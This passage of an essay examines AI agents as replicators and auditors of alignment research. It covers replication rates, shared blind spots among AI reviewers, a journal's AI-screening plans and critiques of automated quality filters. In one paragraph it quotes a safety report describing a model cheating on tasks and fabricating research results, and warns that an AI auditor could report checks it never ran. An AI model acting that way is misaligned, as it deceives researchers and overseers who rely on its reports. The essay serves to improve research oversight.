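| Agent | Run the code | Retrain the model | Rewrite the code | All papers |
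|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |

These are not the strongest models available, and they used only 10% to 26% of the computing time they were allowed, so some failures may have happened because the agent stopped too early. If one of these agents fails to reproduce an alignment paper that has no public code, the failure is almost no evidence against the paper, because the agents fail at least 88% of the time in such cases.

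*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a replication agent called Faraday. The researchers were confident in the results of several papers that Faraday failed to replicate, and they do not treat any of its failures as a sign of a fundamental problem with the original work.

For work that can't be fully public, Navaie proposes that the paper list what it withholds and why, explain how an outsider could get access, and state when the authors will reconsider withholding it. A company could often go further and publish the verdict on each scenario without the prompt or answer. For the honesty paper, a file with 200 rows, each marked deceptive, honest or crashed, would let anyone recompute the percentage and its standard error. Checking the grader or the choice of scenarios would still require someone outside the company to see the material under a confidentiality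 agreement, and readers would have to trust that person's account.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

An audit might use several AI reviewers to reduce the number of missed faults. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, together they miss only 0.1%. But if every model misses the same 5% of faults, the three together miss at least 50 times as many, and adding more models of the same kind would not catch those faults.

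Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to have overlapping errors because the systems share training data and methods, and copies of one model share everything. They argue that evidence can overlap in the same way. Ten papers may each suggest that a new model is safe, but if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they provide little more support than one. An audit could correctly pass all ten and still leave a company far too confident that the model is safe.

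Direct evidence about whether AI models share errors is thin. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues on reviews for ICLR 2026, in which AI reviews varied less than human ones. That result is consistent with shared blind spots, but also with the AI reviewers all noticing the same real problems.

Some results covered earlier point to differences between models. On the SPOT benchmark, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 were good at detecting almost opposite kinds of error, so even models from one company can have very different weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were clearly not interchangeable as judges. They agreed on 22 of the 30 AI-written papers they both judged, compared with about 17 expected by chance given how many each passed. This doesn't measure shared errors, because nobody established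 the correct verdicts.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would provide better evidence. One team would use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. If the second team tried models from several companies, the results would show which errors all the models miss.

The company that makes the auditing model may also have an interest in the result. If Claude audits a safety report on Claude, or GPT-6 one on GPT-6, readers have reason to worry even if the model is impartial. The team behind Faraday disclosed that some papers in its collection came from institutions whose commercial models it had used. Disclosure helps readers, but a second audit with another company's model would help more, and whoever runs the audits could publish every disagreement between the two.

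A model from a neutral company can still be unreliable. R&D World quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, which describes "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". An auditor built on such a model could report a check it never ran. It should save the commands it ran and their output so that a person can repeat a sample of the checks, including some that the paper passed.

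### The Alignment journal and Mirror

In April 2026, the planned Alignment journal described how it intends to use AI tools. Its first priority is to use language models to find suitable reviewers, which is low-risk because an editor can ignore a bad suggestion.

The journal's second priority is to look for mistakes before a paper goes to reviewers. It wants problems that an editor can check, meaning that someone could quote a paragraph or two, explain what is wrong and expect the editor to agree confidently. Examples include wrong facts, faulty mathematics and ignoring a standard counterargument. At first, only the editor would see the results. If the system proves accurate, it might automatically return flagged papers, which authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems.

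This plan fits the evidence well as long as an editor sees the flags first. Most of the flags that Bianchi and colleagues verified were real but minor, and an editor can easily ignore those. Automatic returns would need much better precision. The journal's condition is that flagged problems be "consistently real, significant, and the authors' responsibility", which Bianchi's checker did not meet, though a newer model might. The journal expects few submissions at first, so its editors could check every flag by hand and measure the precision before automating anything.

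The journal also plans to give reviewers an AI report, but only after they have submitted their own reviews. This could waste some effort, but it keeps the AI report from influencing their first impression.

The journal expects that checks designed for clinical trials or standard machine-learning benchmarks "would not transfer well" to alignment research, because the field draws on machine learning, philosophy, game theory and more, and has few settled methods. This is true of Carlisle's test, which needs random assignment to groups, and of statcheck, which needs test statistics. Simpler arithmetic checks would still work. A percentage of 150 prompts has the same possible values in any field, and a classifier's reported accuracy must match its confusion matrix whatever it classifies.

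*Mirror*, published by the Machine Institute, goes much further in using AI. According to its own description, reprinted by The Living Library, language models do and write up all of its research, mostly on interpretability. The institute argues that automated research is already speeding up AI capabilities, and that interpretability will fall behind unless it uses the same methods. It also expects AI systems to learn from minor or confirmatory findings that few humans would have time to read.

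The description doesn't explain how the journal checks its papers, and there are two reasons to check them thoroughly. Over 90% of the 30 projects that Bai and colleagues examined had at least one reproducibility failure, although many of these were technical problems such as missing software packages. *Mirror*'s papers are also meant to become training data for future AI researchers, so an undetected error could reach both the systems that write later papers and those that audit them. Publishing each paper's code, logs and audit results alongside it would at least let later systems see which results had passed a check.

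### What a failed check should decide

Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that current AI tools suit integrity filtering, which looks for basic signs that a paper is what it claims to be, such as real citations and code that produces the reported results. She objects to epistemic filtering, which judges the quality of research by signs such as preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) or successful replication. She argues that nobody has found a set of machine-readable signs that reliably identifies good science.

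Replication doesn't reliably show whether an effect is real. The new study may be too small to detect a real effect, and a flaw built into the experiment can produce the same false result every time. The premature-birth predictions probably had such a flaw. Hullman also used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much a replication helps a reviewer. In the model, a replication helped the reviewer judge whether an effect was large compared with the noise, but not whether its reported direction was right.

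The interpretability audit illustrates Hullman's worry. MechEvalAgent's checklist includes statistical significance, and leaving it out was the most common consistency failure. A p-value may be useful when a study compares two training methods, but it adds little when researchers switch off one part of a model and the behaviour disappears in every test. If a journal required p-values anyway, authors would add them without improving their experiments.

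Hullman's distinction is less clear in alignment research. Rerunning the code counts as an integrity check, but Hullman acknowledges that a failed rerun is hard to interpret if the software is difficult to rebuild or the results vary from run to run. Both problems are common in experiments on language models. A paper would also fail the check, through no fault of its authors, if its experiments used a model that the provider has since withdrawn.

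One of Hullman's remedies is to specify what each signal is supposed to reveal, what decision it should affect, when it fails and how authors might adapt to it. This would be worth doing for integrity checks too. For example, a GRIM failure on a refusal rate suggests that the percentage and the number of prompts don't describe the same cases, and it should lead the auditor to ask the authors about the mismatch. The check doesn't work if the grader gives partial credit. Authors could avoid failing it by rounding to whole percentages, which would make their papers less informative.

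Hullman also warns that leaving the final decision to a person doesn't solve the problem. Busy reviewers often rely too heavily on a tool's output, and if the tool's developers can't explain what a flag means, reviewers are unlikely to work it out.

A more hopeful view is that AI auditing will mainly help researchers who want to be trusted. A team could invite an audit and publish the results, giving readers a reason to trust its work that a careless team couldn't easily match. Audits are unlikely to eliminate fraud, because cheats could learn to pass them or publish where nobody requires them. But they could still reduce honest mistakes, as statcheck seems to have done at the journals that adopted it.

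Critics also argue that requiring open data and rewarding careful human review would do more good than AI tools. An AI audit of alignment research probably needs open data anyway, since most of the faults in the table can't be detected without code, logs or the models' answers. Human review is still needed to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Readers learn little from a voluntary audit unless they know which errors the auditor would have caught, so the auditor should report what share of errors planted in similar safety papers it found, and list the claims it could not check.
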